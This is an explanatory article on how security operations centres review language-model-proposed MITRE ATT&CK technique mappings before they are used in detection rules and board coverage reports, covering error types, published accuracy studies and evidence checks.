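# Human review of AI-generated threat classifications before they reach detection rules and executive reports

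## What a threat classification is and where it is used

In computer security, a threat classification is a label that links something an attacker did to an entry in a shared catalogue of attacker behaviour. The widely used catalogue is ATT&CK, published in numbered releases by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. Each entry has an identifier, such as T1003 for credential dumping, the theft of passwords and similar secrets from a computer's operating system. A mapping is the claim that a piece of evidence shows the behaviour described in a particular entry. Analysts have long written mappings by hand, and language models now propose them too, from written reports or raw logs. Somebody has to decide which proposals to believe, because mappings are usually reused outside the document where they first appear.

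### The team and its paperwork

A security operations centre (SOC) usually makes that decision. This team monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and maintains the rules that raise them. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, divide a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response. Junior analysts (tier 1) sort the alerts that software raises, discard the false alarms and pass the rest to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 handles major incidents and looks for intruders that no alert has caught, and a fourth tier manages the operation. Response means containing the attack, removing the intruder and repairing the damage. The central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them.

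A detection rule is a query or pattern that raises an alert when logged events match it. For example, the query in Splunk's *Detect Credential Dumping through LSASS access* reads events from Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, and selects those with code 10, which record one process opening another. It then keeps only the events where the target is lsass.exe, the Windows process that handles logons, and the opener asked for permission to read that process's memory. The rule also has a tag, T1003.001, which shows people what the query is for. The query doesn't use the tag, so it would match the same events even if the tag were wrong.

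A threat report is a written account of an attack or an attacker. The SOC may write it after an incident, or a government agency or security company may publish it. WA SOC's *T1003.001*, a page from the Western Australian government's SOC, is a working form for detecting and hunting credential dumping. It names activity by the hacking group Volt Typhoon as the related threat, and its references include a government advisory on Chinese state-sponsored intruders. Only the identifier T1003.001 links the advisory to the detection work.

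Matching observed events to standard techniques by hand is slow. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations who routinely produce and share threat intelligence. Ten named this matching as a recurring difficulty and 13 picked it as a job where AI could help, but only three listed language models among their main ways of analysing logs. The sample is small, and the survey is better evidence of demand for AI in this task than of how common its use has become since.

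### How MITRE organises ATT&CK

The catalogue is organised in levels, and credential dumping is an example of how they fit together. The top level is the tactic, which is the attacker's goal, in this case Credential Access. The next level is the technique, which is a way of reaching that goal. T1003, OS Credential Dumping, covers taking secrets from the operating system's caches, memory or other structures. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and its identifier adds three digits after a dot. T1003.001 targets LSASS, the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service, which runs as lsass.exe. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) explains that Windows keeps credential material in that process's memory after a user logs on, and that anyone with administrator or system rights can harvest it.

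A procedure, the level below a sub-technique, is what a particular attacker did in a particular case. For example, the group that MITRE lists as HAFNIUM dumped LSASS memory with ProcDump, a legitimate Microsoft utility, while APT5 used the Windows Task Manager. Many other procedure entries under T1003.001 mention Mimikatz, a credential-theft program, but MITRE notes that reading LSASS memory is only one of the many ways Mimikatz can obtain credentials. A report that mentions only Mimikatz is therefore stronger evidence for the parent technique than for the sub-technique.

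The digits after the dot affect which detection guidance applies. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported that release 18, of October 2025, made MITRE's biggest changes to the defensive side of the catalogue. Techniques now link to "detection strategies" that specify what to look for and in which logs. For T1003.001, MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) describes an unusual process that opens lsass.exe with full access and then dumps memory, creates a file or changes the registry. It lists five Sysmon event codes and one Windows Security event as sources, and leaves some settings to the local team, such as how many minutes may pass between the access and the dump file.

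MITRE's *Credential Dumping via Sensitive Memory and Registry Access Correlation* (2025) is a separate strategy for the parent technique, with three analytics where the sub-technique has one. It also covers the registry files where Windows stores local account secrets, and its log sources include access to Active Directory, the Windows directory of users and machines. A team that accepts T1003 when the evidence shows T1003.001, or the reverse, will collect different logs and write a different rule than it would have with the correct classification.

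### The current release and what has moved

The current release is version 20, of 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its Enterprise section, which covers ordinary office and cloud systems. A mapping to that section could therefore use any of 706 technique and sub-technique identifiers. Mobile devices and industrial control systems (ICS) have separate sections. The mapping guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which many teams still use, describes version 12, of 2022, so its counts are out of date.

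Identifiers also go out of use. MITRE *revokes* an entry when another entry replaces it and *deprecates* an entry when nothing replaces it. MITRE sometimes restores an entry, as when version 20 brought back a Mobile technique last seen in version 11.

MITRE's *Version History* dates the two releases of 2025 to 22 April (version 17) and 28 October (version 18). Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, was more disruptive for anyone who maintains mappings. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that this version split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the security vendor Cymulate, Stealth covers blending in, for example by masquerading or obfuscation, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking security controls. Stealth kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, so a tag that carries only the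 number looks current but now has a narrower meaning.

Version 19 also changed techniques. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its SIEM, explains that the software flags every rule that carries the old Defense Evasion tactic, T1562 (Impair Defenses) or one of the sub-techniques that MITRE merged into the new T1685, or any other identifier revoked in version 19. Some identifiers are new, such as T1684 (Social Engineering). In the ICS section, MITRE revoked nine stand-alone techniques and replaced them with sub-techniques. For example, "Default Credentials" is now under "Insecure Credentials". Version 20 added a net five techniques and four sub-techniques to Enterprise, and its notes list no Enterprise technique as revoked.

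An identifier can therefore be valid in the release a model learned from and obsolete in the one the SOC uses. Using a language model can partly solve this problem. Vasan and colleagues point out that a team can give it the current catalogue along with its instructions, whereas purpose-built classifiers need retraining whenever ATT&CK changes.

### From a log entry to a rule and to the boardroom

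Suppose Sysmon records that an unfamiliar program opened lsass.exe with full access, and that a dump file appeared in a temporary folder seconds later. An analyst writes this up in two sentences of an incident report. A model receives the report, with an instruction to list the ATT&CK techniques in it, and returns "T1003.001". (It could also have received the logs directly. That is the harder task, because a report often states the behaviour in words close to the catalogue's own, and a log leaves the reader to infer it.)

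At this stage the mapping is only a line of text on one analyst's screen. A bad mapping is easiest to stop here, because the analyst can compare it with the evidence before anyone stores it. Once accepted, the mapping may enter a threat intelligence platform, a database through which organisations exchange such findings, and reach other SOCs that never see the original log. A second person can check it before the organisation shares it.

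One use of the classification inside the organisation is in detection rules. A detection engineer looks for a rule that already covers the identifier. If there is none, the engineer can start from MITRE's detection strategy, choose the log sources it lists and write a query. If a suitable rule exists, the engineer may just add a tag. Many SOCs draw on Sigma, an open format and public library of detection rules whose entries all carry ATT&CK tags. Vasan and colleagues found Sigma rules for 61 of the 62 techniques in their test data. A reviewer can check the rule before it goes live. The query and the tag need separate checks, since either can be right while the other is wrong.

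The other route leads to the coverage map, a chart of ATT&CK techniques that shows by colour which ones the organisation claims to detect. The chart is stored as a list. In the file for MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), each entry has an identifier, a tactic, an on/off switch, a colour and a short comment. The map is easily turned into a slide for the board, showing how much of the catalogue the organisation covers, which attackers use the uncovered part, and what it would cost to close the gap. Executives are an intended audience for this material. *CISA Releases Best Practice Guidance to Help Organizations Map Adversary Behavior* (Goldstein, 2021), which announced the first edition of the CISA guide, lists them alongside network defenders among the readers whom threat intelligence serves. But a director looking at the slide sees only a coloured cell, because the two sentences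 about lsass.exe are several documents away. The person who colours the map or writes the board paper can ask for those sentences.

The two routes are connected because a SIEM can build its coverage view from the tags on its rules. Elastic's SIEM has such a view, which also flags outdated rules. A wrong tag on a good rule then creates a false claim of coverage that nobody decided to make. Even correct tags show less than the colours in the view suggest. The *Blog Posts* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, describe a case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs. The Center concluded from it that mappings alone do not show how deep or how good the detection is.

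### Precision, recall and F1

A *fabricated* mapping has an identifier that does not exist, or names a technique with no support in the evidence. A *misclassified* mapping labels a real behaviour with the wrong technique. An *omission* is a technique that the evidence shows but the model leaves out.

Researchers score a model's output against a list of correct mappings that human analysts have drawn up. *Precision* is the share of the model's mappings that are right. *Recall* is the share of the correct mappings that the model found. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

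F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, Vasan and colleagues gave models the activity logs of 45 malware samples, in which two analysts had labelled 254 techniques. Claude Opus 4.8 named 227 of the 254, missed 27, and named 161 more that the analysts had not labelled.

- Precision: 227 ÷ (227 + 161) = 0.59
- Recall: 227 ÷ (227 + 27) = 0.89
- F1: 2 × 0.59 × 0.89 ÷ (0.59 + 0.89) = 0.71

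GLM 5.2, an open-weights model, scored almost the same F1 on the same logs, 0.72, but with 186 right, 74 wrong and 68 missed, giving a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.73. A reviewer has to strike out many of the first model's proposals. GLM 5.2's output needs fewer deletions but omits more of the techniques that occurred, and a reviewer cannot find those omissions by reading the list of proposals. F1 does not show this difference. It also counts a misclassification twice, because a behaviour under the wrong label is one wrong assertion and one omission.

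### An invented example

The company, intrusion, report and model's answer in this example are all invented. A freight company's SOC has investigated an incident on one computer in its finance department, and an analyst has written the following short threat report, with its sentences numbered.

> (1) The intruder ran a PowerShell script on the workstation. (2) The script created a scheduled task that started a program every hour. (3) The program had the same name as a Windows system file, svchost.exe, but ran from the folder C:\Users\Public. (4) It exchanged traffic with an outside address on port 443. (5) At the end of the session, the intruder deleted the script and two temporary files it had written.

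PowerShell is the command language built into Windows, and encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. The analyst gives the report to a language model and asks which ATT&CK Enterprise techniques it contains. The model returns six identifiers, each with a short label in its own words, but does not quote any sentence from the report to support them.

| Identifier | The model's label |
|---|---|
| T1059.001 | PowerShell |
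| T1053.005 | Scheduled task |
| T1071.001 | Web protocols for command and control |
| T1485 | Data destruction |
| T1003.001 | Credential dumping from LSASS memory |
| T1070.099 | Indicator removal: artefact clean-up |

The SOC wants to tag its detection rules with these mappings this week. Its coverage map goes to the board at the end of the quarter.

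## How model-generated mappings go wrong, and how often

The six identifiers that the freight company's model returned could be wrong in several ways. A reviewer can spot some errors by looking up the identifier in ATT&CK, but can find others only by comparing the mapping with the incident report. Published tests rarely separate the two kinds. Most count the model's mappings that are missing from a list of correct answers, whatever the reason, so readers also need to know which kinds of error a reported rate includes.

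### Six kinds of error

The easiest error to catch is an identifier that does not exist, because a search of the catalogue will not find it. One example is T1070.099, in the last row of the freight company's table. T1070 (Indicator Removal) has no sub-technique numbered 099, but the identifier looks plausible because T1070 is a real technique with numbered sub-techniques.

A model can also pair a real identifier with another technique's name. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests drawn from the daily work of a large technology company's threat analysts, reproduces a model's answer that pairs T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control". In ATT&CK, T1556.004 is Network Device Authentication, in which an attacker tampers with the login check on equipment such as routers. Bypassing User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for permission before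 a program gets administrator rights, is a separate entry with its own number. A check that the number exists would pass this answer. A SIEM that sorts by the number would then file it under one technique, while a person who reads the name would take it for another. The paper gives one example and no rate, so it is evidence that the mismatch happens, but not of how often.

Some mappings match the catalogue but have no evidence behind them. T1003.001 exists, and the freight company's model gave it the right label, but the report's five sentences don't mention passwords, lsass.exe or a memory dump.

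In a misclassified mapping, the reported behaviour did happen, but it is assigned to the wrong technique. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), a "systematisation of knowledge" review that also re-tests earlier work, uses the Windows registry, the database of system settings, as its example. An attacker who edits the registry so that a program starts at every logon is using T1547.001, Registry Run Keys. T1112, Modify Registry, also involves editing the registry, but the attacker's purpose is different. Even an expert often can't tell that purpose from one sentence of a report.

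An outdated identifier was correct in an earlier release, as T1562 was before version 19. It does little harm to the analyst's understanding of the attack, but software that groups rules by identifier may put the mapping in the wrong place or drop it.

The last kind is the omission, which never appears on the model's list at all.

Most scoring programs compare only technique IDs, so a wrong name next to a correct ID doesn't affect the score. They count an invented ID, an outdated ID and an unsupported technique alike as a *false positive*, meaning a mapping that is absent from the correct answers, and they count an omission as a *false negative*.

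### Where the errors come from

A language model produces an identifier as it produces any other text, by continuing patterns it learned in training. Unless somebody connects it to the catalogue, it does not look up T1556.004. Technique numbers are easy to get wrong this way because nothing in digits like "1556.004" indicates network equipment, and a neighbouring number looks just as likely. Chen and colleagues blame the mismatched name on the lack of an outside source to check against. They show the same weakness in a false indicator, where a model reported the ID of a software change as the hash of a malicious file.

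Giving the model the ATT&CK catalogue solves part of this problem. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a multi-step method for extracting techniques, instructs the model to choose only from the identifiers in a supplied copy of ATT&CK. This helps prevent invented identifiers and, if the copy is current, outdated ones. It does little to stop the model from choosing a real technique that never occurred, since that technique is also on the list.

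Models seem to propose unsupported techniques largely because they fill gaps with what usually happens. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines failures across a wide range of threat-intelligence tasks, including mapping. Four models each proposed a cause for every failure, then proposed again after seeing the others' answers. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers. This produced 15 causes in three groups: spurious correlation, contradictory knowledge and constrained generalisation. The causes are useful to a reviewer, but the percentages cover all the tasks together, so they can't serve as error rates for mapping.

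*Spurious correlation* means treating things that often appear together as evidence for one another. For example, a model may attribute an intrusion to a particular attacker because it involved Mimikatz, although many unrelated attackers use that tool. A model may also treat ATT&CK's sequence of tactics as a chain of cause and effect. Intruders who run scripts and set up scheduled tasks often go on to steal credentials, so a model that has learned this pattern may include credential dumping in its mapping of a report that never mentions it. This would explain the T1003.001 in the freight company's list.

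A model can fabricate a mapping by reporting a sensible prediction as an observation. In an example that Meng and colleagues use for another purpose, a healthcare network detects traffic to domains linked to QakBot, a family of malware. Its security team connects the domains to a known group and predicts from the group's record that the intruders will next deploy Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised machines, and eventually ransomware. If a model listed the ransomware technique among those already seen on the network, that mapping would be fabricated.

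Searching for background documents before answering can introduce errors into a model's mappings. In one of Meng and colleagues' cases, a threat report cited only PrintNightmare, one of many vulnerabilities listed in a monthly Microsoft security bulletin. Given the bulletin, GPT-5 inferred that attackers had exploited all the listed vulnerabilities in the same campaign. Meng and colleagues call this *co-mention bias* and note that it can also attach unrelated ATT&CK techniques to an intrusion. When a retrieved document supports a technique, a reviewer should therefore check whether the document is about this incident.

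*Contradictory knowledge* covers sources that disagree, including old advisories that newer ones have superseded. Successive ATT&CK releases are a clear example, although Meng and colleagues don't single them out. Years of reports, rules and blog posts use T1562, which was correct until April 2026. In training data drawn from that material, T1562 appears far more often than T1685, if T1685 appears at all.

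*Constrained generalisation* is poor performance on whatever was rare or absent in training. Results from Cheng and colleagues fit this description. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason step by step about threat reports. Its average F1 was 62.5% for techniques that appeared in more than 20 of the reports and 30.8% for those in fewer than five. Human reviewers are also least likely to know the rare techniques by heart.

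The usual explanation for misclassification is that some catalogue entries are similar. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much misclassification this explains. They turned each technique's official description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and called two descriptions similar if their embeddings' cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means that they point in the same direction). For each false positive from their best-performing method, they then looked for a similar description among the correct answers. One pair they found was T1587, Develop Capabilities, and T1588, Obtain Capabilities, which differ in whether the attacker built the tools or got them from somebody else.

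The effect was smaller than I would expect from how often people mention it... so the counts deserve a look.

The method produced 65 false positives over three attack campaigns. Of these, 13 (20%) had a close counterpart among the correct answers, with the share ranging from 12.5% in one campaign to 33.3% in another. More of them, 38 of the 65, shared a tactic with the nearest correct technique. Some of this overlap is chance, because Defense Evasion, one of the tactics most often shared, was a very large category before MITRE split it. Still, many wrong labels match the attacker's goal, so they will look reasonable to a reviewer who reads quickly.

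The opposite problem occurs when a report describes a technique in words that its catalogue entry doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues give the example of malware that writes itself to the Run registry key to survive a reboot. This is T1547, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, but the report's wording has almost nothing in common with that name, and "Modify Registry" looks like a closer match.

### A test on raw evidence

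Vasan and colleagues got the malware logs for their test by running 49 samples in a security vendor's *sandbox*, an isolated system that records what a program does to files, the registry, other processes and the network. Each report listed thousands of events, many of them ordinary system activity. The vendor's software supplied initial technique labels. Two analysts then worked independently to decide the final labels and settled every disagreement by discussion.

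Four of the reports were used to adjust the prompts and scoring code over three versions. The other 45, with 254 labelled techniques, were held out for the test. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 each received a whole report with a single instruction and no list of candidate techniques. Each model processed every report three times, with some randomness allowed in the output, and a technique counted only if it appeared in at least two of the three answers.

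| Model | Right | Wrong | Missed | Wrong, as a share of proposals | Missed, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 41% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 34% | 21% |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 28% | 27% |

Opus 4.8 had a precision of 0.59, so 41% of the techniques it proposed were wrong. An average report had between five and six labelled techniques. Opus 4.8 proposed between eight and nine, of which three or four were wrong. If its misses were evenly spread, it missed one labelled technique in about three out of five reports. GLM 5.2 proposed about six techniques per report, of which one or two were wrong, and missed one or two labelled techniques.

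Because of the two-out-of-three rule, every wrong mapping in the table had appeared in at least two runs. Suppose a model adds a particular unsupported technique in one run out of ten. If the runs are independent, the technique will appear in at least two of three runs about 3% of the time. If the model adds it in nine runs out of ten, that figure rises to 97%. A SOC that reruns the same prompt and keeps only what recurs will therefore remove most occasional errors but few habitual ones.

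The counts also give a rough idea of the types of error. When a model mislabels a behaviour, it normally misses the correct label too. Opus 4.8 missed only 27 labels, so if each missed label accounts for at most one wrong mapping, at least 134 of its 161 wrong mappings were additions rather than substitutions. Most of the work of reviewing its output is therefore deleting techniques that don't need replacing. The same subtraction gives at least 49 additions for GPT-5.5 and at least six for GLM 5.2. Nearly all of GLM 5.2's errors could be real behaviours under the wrong label, though the totals can't confirm this.

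Vasan and colleagues also found that all three models missed masquerading (T1036), in which an attacker disguises something malicious as legitimate, although the analysts had labelled it in 21 reports. For ten techniques, every model both left out the technique where the analysts had labelled it and asserted it where they had not.

 The models evidently had these techniques in their vocabulary. What they got wrong was whether the evidence in a particular report was enough.

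When the scoring also required the right sub-technique, the share of wrong proposals rose to 45% for Opus 4.8, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for GLM 5.2. The increase was fairly small because a model that found the right parent technique usually found the right sub-technique too.

For comparison, the researchers converted the same logs into the format that Sigma rules require and ran the public rules on them. The rules found 37 of the 254 techniques and raised 160 false positives, for an F1 of 0.16. Almost half of the applicable rules look for suspicious process launches and command lines, but malware that calls the operating system directly leaves few of these. The models did far better, and a SOC that rejects them because of the 41% should check how its existing tools would score.

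Two cautions apply to the percentages. "Wrong" means absent from the analysts' labels, so a correct proposal counted against the model if both analysts had overlooked the technique. The logs came from single malware samples run in a sandbox, with no human intruder moving between machines and no employees at work. Vasan and colleagues expect the results and the errors to change as models advance.

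### Tests on published threat reports

Most other tests start from published reports, which ought to be easier to map than logs. The scores, however, vary enormously.

Büchel and colleagues found 40 relevant works, many of which used private data and their own versions of the technique list, and rebuilt the underlying methods to run them all under the same conditions. The methods fall into three families. The oldest uses hand-written language rules that search for combinations of terms, such as "modify" and "Windows Registry". Another trains a classifier on sentences that people have labelled. The newest asks a generative language model to identify the technique.

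The methods ranked differently in closed-set and open-set tests. In a *closed-set* test, the possible techniques are known beforehand, so developers can tune a method to them. Classifiers and generative models did best under these conditions. An *open-set* test allows any technique in ATT&CK, as a real report does. As the number of possible techniques grew, the old rule-based approach overtook both. Büchel and colleagues note that most papers evaluate their methods on closed sets, so most published scores come from the more favorable conditions.

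Büchel and colleagues also report "a kind of performance limit" that existing approaches seemingly could not overcome. Haque and colleagues, who replicated the study, put its best F1 at 72.5%. The proposed explanation concerns the data and the ATT&CK catalogue more than the models. Public datasets are small, cover a fraction of ATT&CK and contain many examples of a few techniques, and some catalogue entries are hard to distinguish using a single sentence. If the reference labels are uncertain, a better model can't score much higher. Büchel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that automatic extraction was not reliable enough to use without people.

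It is less clear how far this limit applies to today's large models. Haque and colleagues say they kept the original configurations, and the generative model they list for the extraction itself is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. So the finding that rules beat generative models in realistic conditions probably comes from a much weaker model than those in Vasan and colleagues' experiment. The point about ambiguous entries and poor datasets doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

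Haque and colleagues tested whether reading several reports about the same attack helps, using 90 reports on three campaigns: SolarWinds, in which attackers tampered with a company's software updates; XZ Utils, a backdoor hidden in an open-source compression tool; and Log4j, a flaw in a widely used logging library. They ran 29 methods on each report and counted a technique as found if the method identified it in any report on the campaign. The best F1 was 78.6% for SolarWinds and 54.9% for XZ Utils. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports.

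The generative methods had a median F1 of 60.1% on the pooled campaigns, against 47.7% on single reports. The rule-based methods rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the trained classifiers fell from 59.3% to 41.5%. The evidence for pooling is weakened because the single-report scores came from two other datasets, and the change of test material may have caused part of the gains or part of the fall. Pooling also creates a risk for a SOC, because one unsupported technique in one report goes on the list for the whole campaign.

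CyberThreat-Eval reported some of the lowest figures. Chen and colleagues compared models' mappings with expert labels for 1,565 tactics, techniques and procedures in threat articles. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23, so almost three quarters of its mappings were wrong and it missed more than three quarters of the correct ones. The reasoning model o3-mini had a higher precision, 0.35, but a lower recall, 0.18. A version of GPT-4o with additional training on the company's own security data did worse than the standard version on both measures, with a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.18.

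The same team built an agent that searches for more sources, checks technical details against outside databases and uses expert feedback. The agent raised o3-mini's precision from 0.35 to 0.42 and GPT-4o's from 0.28 to 0.31, but recall fell slightly for all four models tested. Checks of this kind remove wrong mappings but can't be expected to add missing ones.

Cheng and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4o by dividing up the work. Their method has four steps:

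1. The model breaks the report into single actions and keeps details such as tool names and registry paths.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, finds the passage that best matches each action by comparing words.
3. The model sees only the action and that passage, and proposes several different techniques that might fit.
4. The model compares each proposal with the passage and with MITRE's official description, and scores how well the text supports it. Proposals below 0.7 drop out.

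On 150 full reports, the method had a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%, meaning about 18% of its final mappings were wrong. Its F1 was 87%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o with a single step-by-step prompt. Asking the model to write questions about its first answer, answer them and revise raised F1 only to 59%. It seems to matter that the check works from a short passage and the official definition. The result needs an independent test, though, since the same team designed the method and assembled the 150 reports.

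Meng and colleagues tested 15 models on extracting tactics, techniques and procedures. F1 scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, and GPT-5 scored highest. Models trained specifically for security had no clear advantage over the best general ones.

### Why these scores don't form a league table

GPT-4o's results alone show the difficulty. The table's 0.25 for CyberThreat-Eval is calculated from the published precision and recall, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

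| Test | Input | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Threat articles | GPT-4o | 0.25 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Separate sentences, pooled by report | GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.13 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Full reports | GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.58 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Full reports | GPT-4o, four-step method | 0.87 |
| Vasan and colleagues | Sandbox logs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 |
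| Haque and colleagues | Pooled reports on SolarWinds | Best of 29 methods | 0.79 |
| Haque and colleagues | Pooled reports on XZ Utils | Best of 29 methods | 0.55 |

Cheng and colleagues gave the same model the same kind of prompt on two datasets. Its F1 was 13% on a corrected version of TRAM, a widely used collection of labelled sentences, and 58% on the other dataset. That 45-point gap is larger than the gap between most methods that researchers have compared. Vasan and colleagues' large models scored 0.71 or 0.72 reading sandbox logs, which is close to the USENIX study's 72.5% limit for older methods labelling sentences. Because scores depend so much on the material, that similarity is a coincidence.

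Inputs also differ in whether they already contain ATT&CK identifiers. Many published reports end with a table of them, which a model can copy. Haque and colleagues removed every report that named identifiers in its text, so their test is harder in this respect than much of what a SOC reads each day.

The sets of reference labels differ in size and detail. TRAM covers 50 techniques, Cheng and colleagues' 150 reports cover 125, and Vasan and colleagues' labels include 62. Cheng and colleagues' method proposes only parent techniques, so it does not have to distinguish between sub-techniques such as T1003.001 and its neighbours. Human annotators also disagree over some labels, and each team resolves these disagreements differently.

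F1 scores are also hard to compare across papers because the papers calculate them differently. Vasan and colleagues add up the right, wrong and missed mappings from all the reports and calculate one F1. Cheng and colleagues calculate an F1 for each report and take the average, and Haque and colleagues give every technique equal weight, however rare it is. Suppose a model maps two reports, with no wrong mappings in either. One contains a single technique, which the model finds, and the other contains ten, of which it finds two. The F1 scores of the two reports are 1.00 and 0.33, with an average of 0.67. Adding up the counts for the same answers gives three right and eight missed, and an F1 of 0.43.

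Comparisons within one test avoid these problems because the material, labels and calculations stay the same. Readers can fairly conclude from Vasan and colleagues that Opus 4.8 adds more unsupported techniques than GLM 5.2 on sandbox logs, and from Cheng and colleagues that the four-step method beats a single prompt on the reports they tested. A SOC cannot use either result as the error rate for its own incident reports, which differ from all of this material in style, length and the techniques they describe.

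## Checking one mapping against its evidence

A published error rate doesn't show which of a SOC's own mappings are wrong, so the SOC has to check each one. A program should first compare the identifier with the catalogue, which it does faster and more reliably than a person. This saves reviewers from searching a report for evidence of a technique that doesn't exist. A person then reads what the attacker did and decides whether it matches the technique.

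### Checks for software

The program needs a copy of one particular ATT&CK release. "Version 20" is slightly too vague for this purpose, because MITRE has already followed 20.0 with 20.1 and publishes a machine-readable list of the changes between them. Once the team has picked a release, the program can answer four questions about a mapping:

1. Does the identifier exist in the right section of the catalogue (Enterprise, Mobile or ICS)?
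2. Has MITRE revoked or deprecated it? The program can display the replacement for a revoked entry. For a deprecated one, a person must find another technique or drop the mapping.
3. Does the name that the model gave belong to that identifier?
4. Does MITRE list the technique under the tactic that the model named, and for the type of machine involved?

The name check needs some tolerance. The freight company's model wrote "Credential dumping from LSASS memory" for an entry that MITRE calls "LSASS Memory", and a program that required identical text would reject this correct label. But a program that is too tolerant could accept the wrong entry. "File Deletion" is T1070.004 in the Enterprise section, but MITRE's *Indicator Removal on Host* uses the same name for T1630.002, a Mobile entry that also covers wiping a whole device. The simplest solution is for the program to look up the number and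 print the official name beside the model's label for the reviewer to compare.

The correct tactic depends on the ATT&CK release. File Deletion belonged to Defense Evasion until April 2026 and now belongs to Stealth, so a model that learned from older material will often name the wrong tactic for the right technique. Elastic's SIEM automates part of this check by flagging outdated rules. Some techniques also have several tactics. MITRE lists Scheduled Task under Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation, and the program can confirm only that the model chose one of the three. Determining which one the attacker intended requires examining the incident.

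### Valid files, wrong claims

A mapping can pass all four checks and still be false. Vasan and colleagues ran an experiment on a related task that gives some idea of how often this happens. They gave three models an analyst's findings on four intrusions and asked for a file in STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between different organisations' software. The findings listed the software involved, the techniques, the steps of the attack and indicators such as hashes (digital fingerprints) of recovered files.

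A standard STIX library could read every file the models produced, and each file contained all the techniques and indicators supplied. All three models also did well at telling malware from legitimate tools that the intruder had misused, getting 19 of 21 right.

They did much worse on the links between items, which connect either a piece of software to the technique it was used for or a file hash to the software it identifies. The findings supported 38 links in total.

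| Model | Links asserted | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 38 | 29 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 73 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 34 | 14 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found every correct link, but between 43% and 48% of the links they asserted were wrong. Some wrong links connected a hash recovered for one program to other programs as well. Others connected software to techniques that the intruder had not used it for, which is the same sort of error as an unsupported mapping. These errors occurred even though an analyst had already investigated the intrusions and the models only had to connect items on a list. The test covered only four intrusions, so the exact percentages could easily change with more data.

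A file can parse correctly even if it links a program to the wrong technique. Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring every link to cite the finding it is based on. An automated check could then confirm that the finding exists, and a person could judge whether it supports the link.

### Reading for evidence

The same requirement works for ATT&CK mappings. The reviewer first finds the passage or event behind the mapping. If the model quoted a report, a text search will show whether the quotation appears in it. If the model worked from logs, the evidence is a specific event, with its time, machine and event code. A mapping without a supporting passage or event fails at this point, however plausible it looks.

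The reviewer then has to decide what kind of statement the passage is. Malware reports mix accounts of what happened with descriptions of what a program could do, background on the attacker and advice to readers. She, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEVINCE*, a method for mapping such reports with a language model, sort statements into six kinds:

- *Observed*: the report describes the behaviour as having happened.
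- *Capability*: the malware has a function that could do it.
- *Contextual*: background information.
- *Advisory*: defensive advice.
- *Hypothetical*: speculation.
- *Ambiguous*: unclear or weakly supported.

Capability statements are easy to mistake for observations, partly because MITRE's own catalogue contains many of them. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020), the entry for File Deletion, records that the njRAT malware "is capable of deleting files" and that the group APT18 deleted tools and batch files from victims' systems. Only the APT18 example describes something an attacker did. A SOC that finds njRAT on a computer knows that the intruder could have deleted files there, but it needs a log event or some other trace of the deletion to claim that this happened.

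The reviewer next compares the passage with the technique's description. It helps to read the descriptions of the nearest alternatives too, since a passage can fit one entry well and its neighbour better. The description should count for more than the examples underneath it. According to MITRE, File Deletion covers files that an intrusion leaves behind, such as malware and tools. Yet the examples include malware that can delete everything on four drives and a group that deleted critical system files. A reviewer who matched a report against the examples alone could misfile sabotage under this entry.

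The reviewer's last decision is whether to map the behavior to a technique or a sub-technique. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2017) describes the parent technique, T1070, in which attackers delete or alter traces of their activity, and its examples include clearing browser history and removing registry values. If a report mentions only that the intruder "removed traces of the intrusion", the evidence supports T1070. If it mentions that the intruder deleted an installer, the evidence supports the sub-technique T1070.004, and the reviewer should choose it because it leads to more specific detection guidance. If nothing shows that the intruder removed any traces, moving up to T1070 doesn't fix the mapping, because the evidence supports neither entry.

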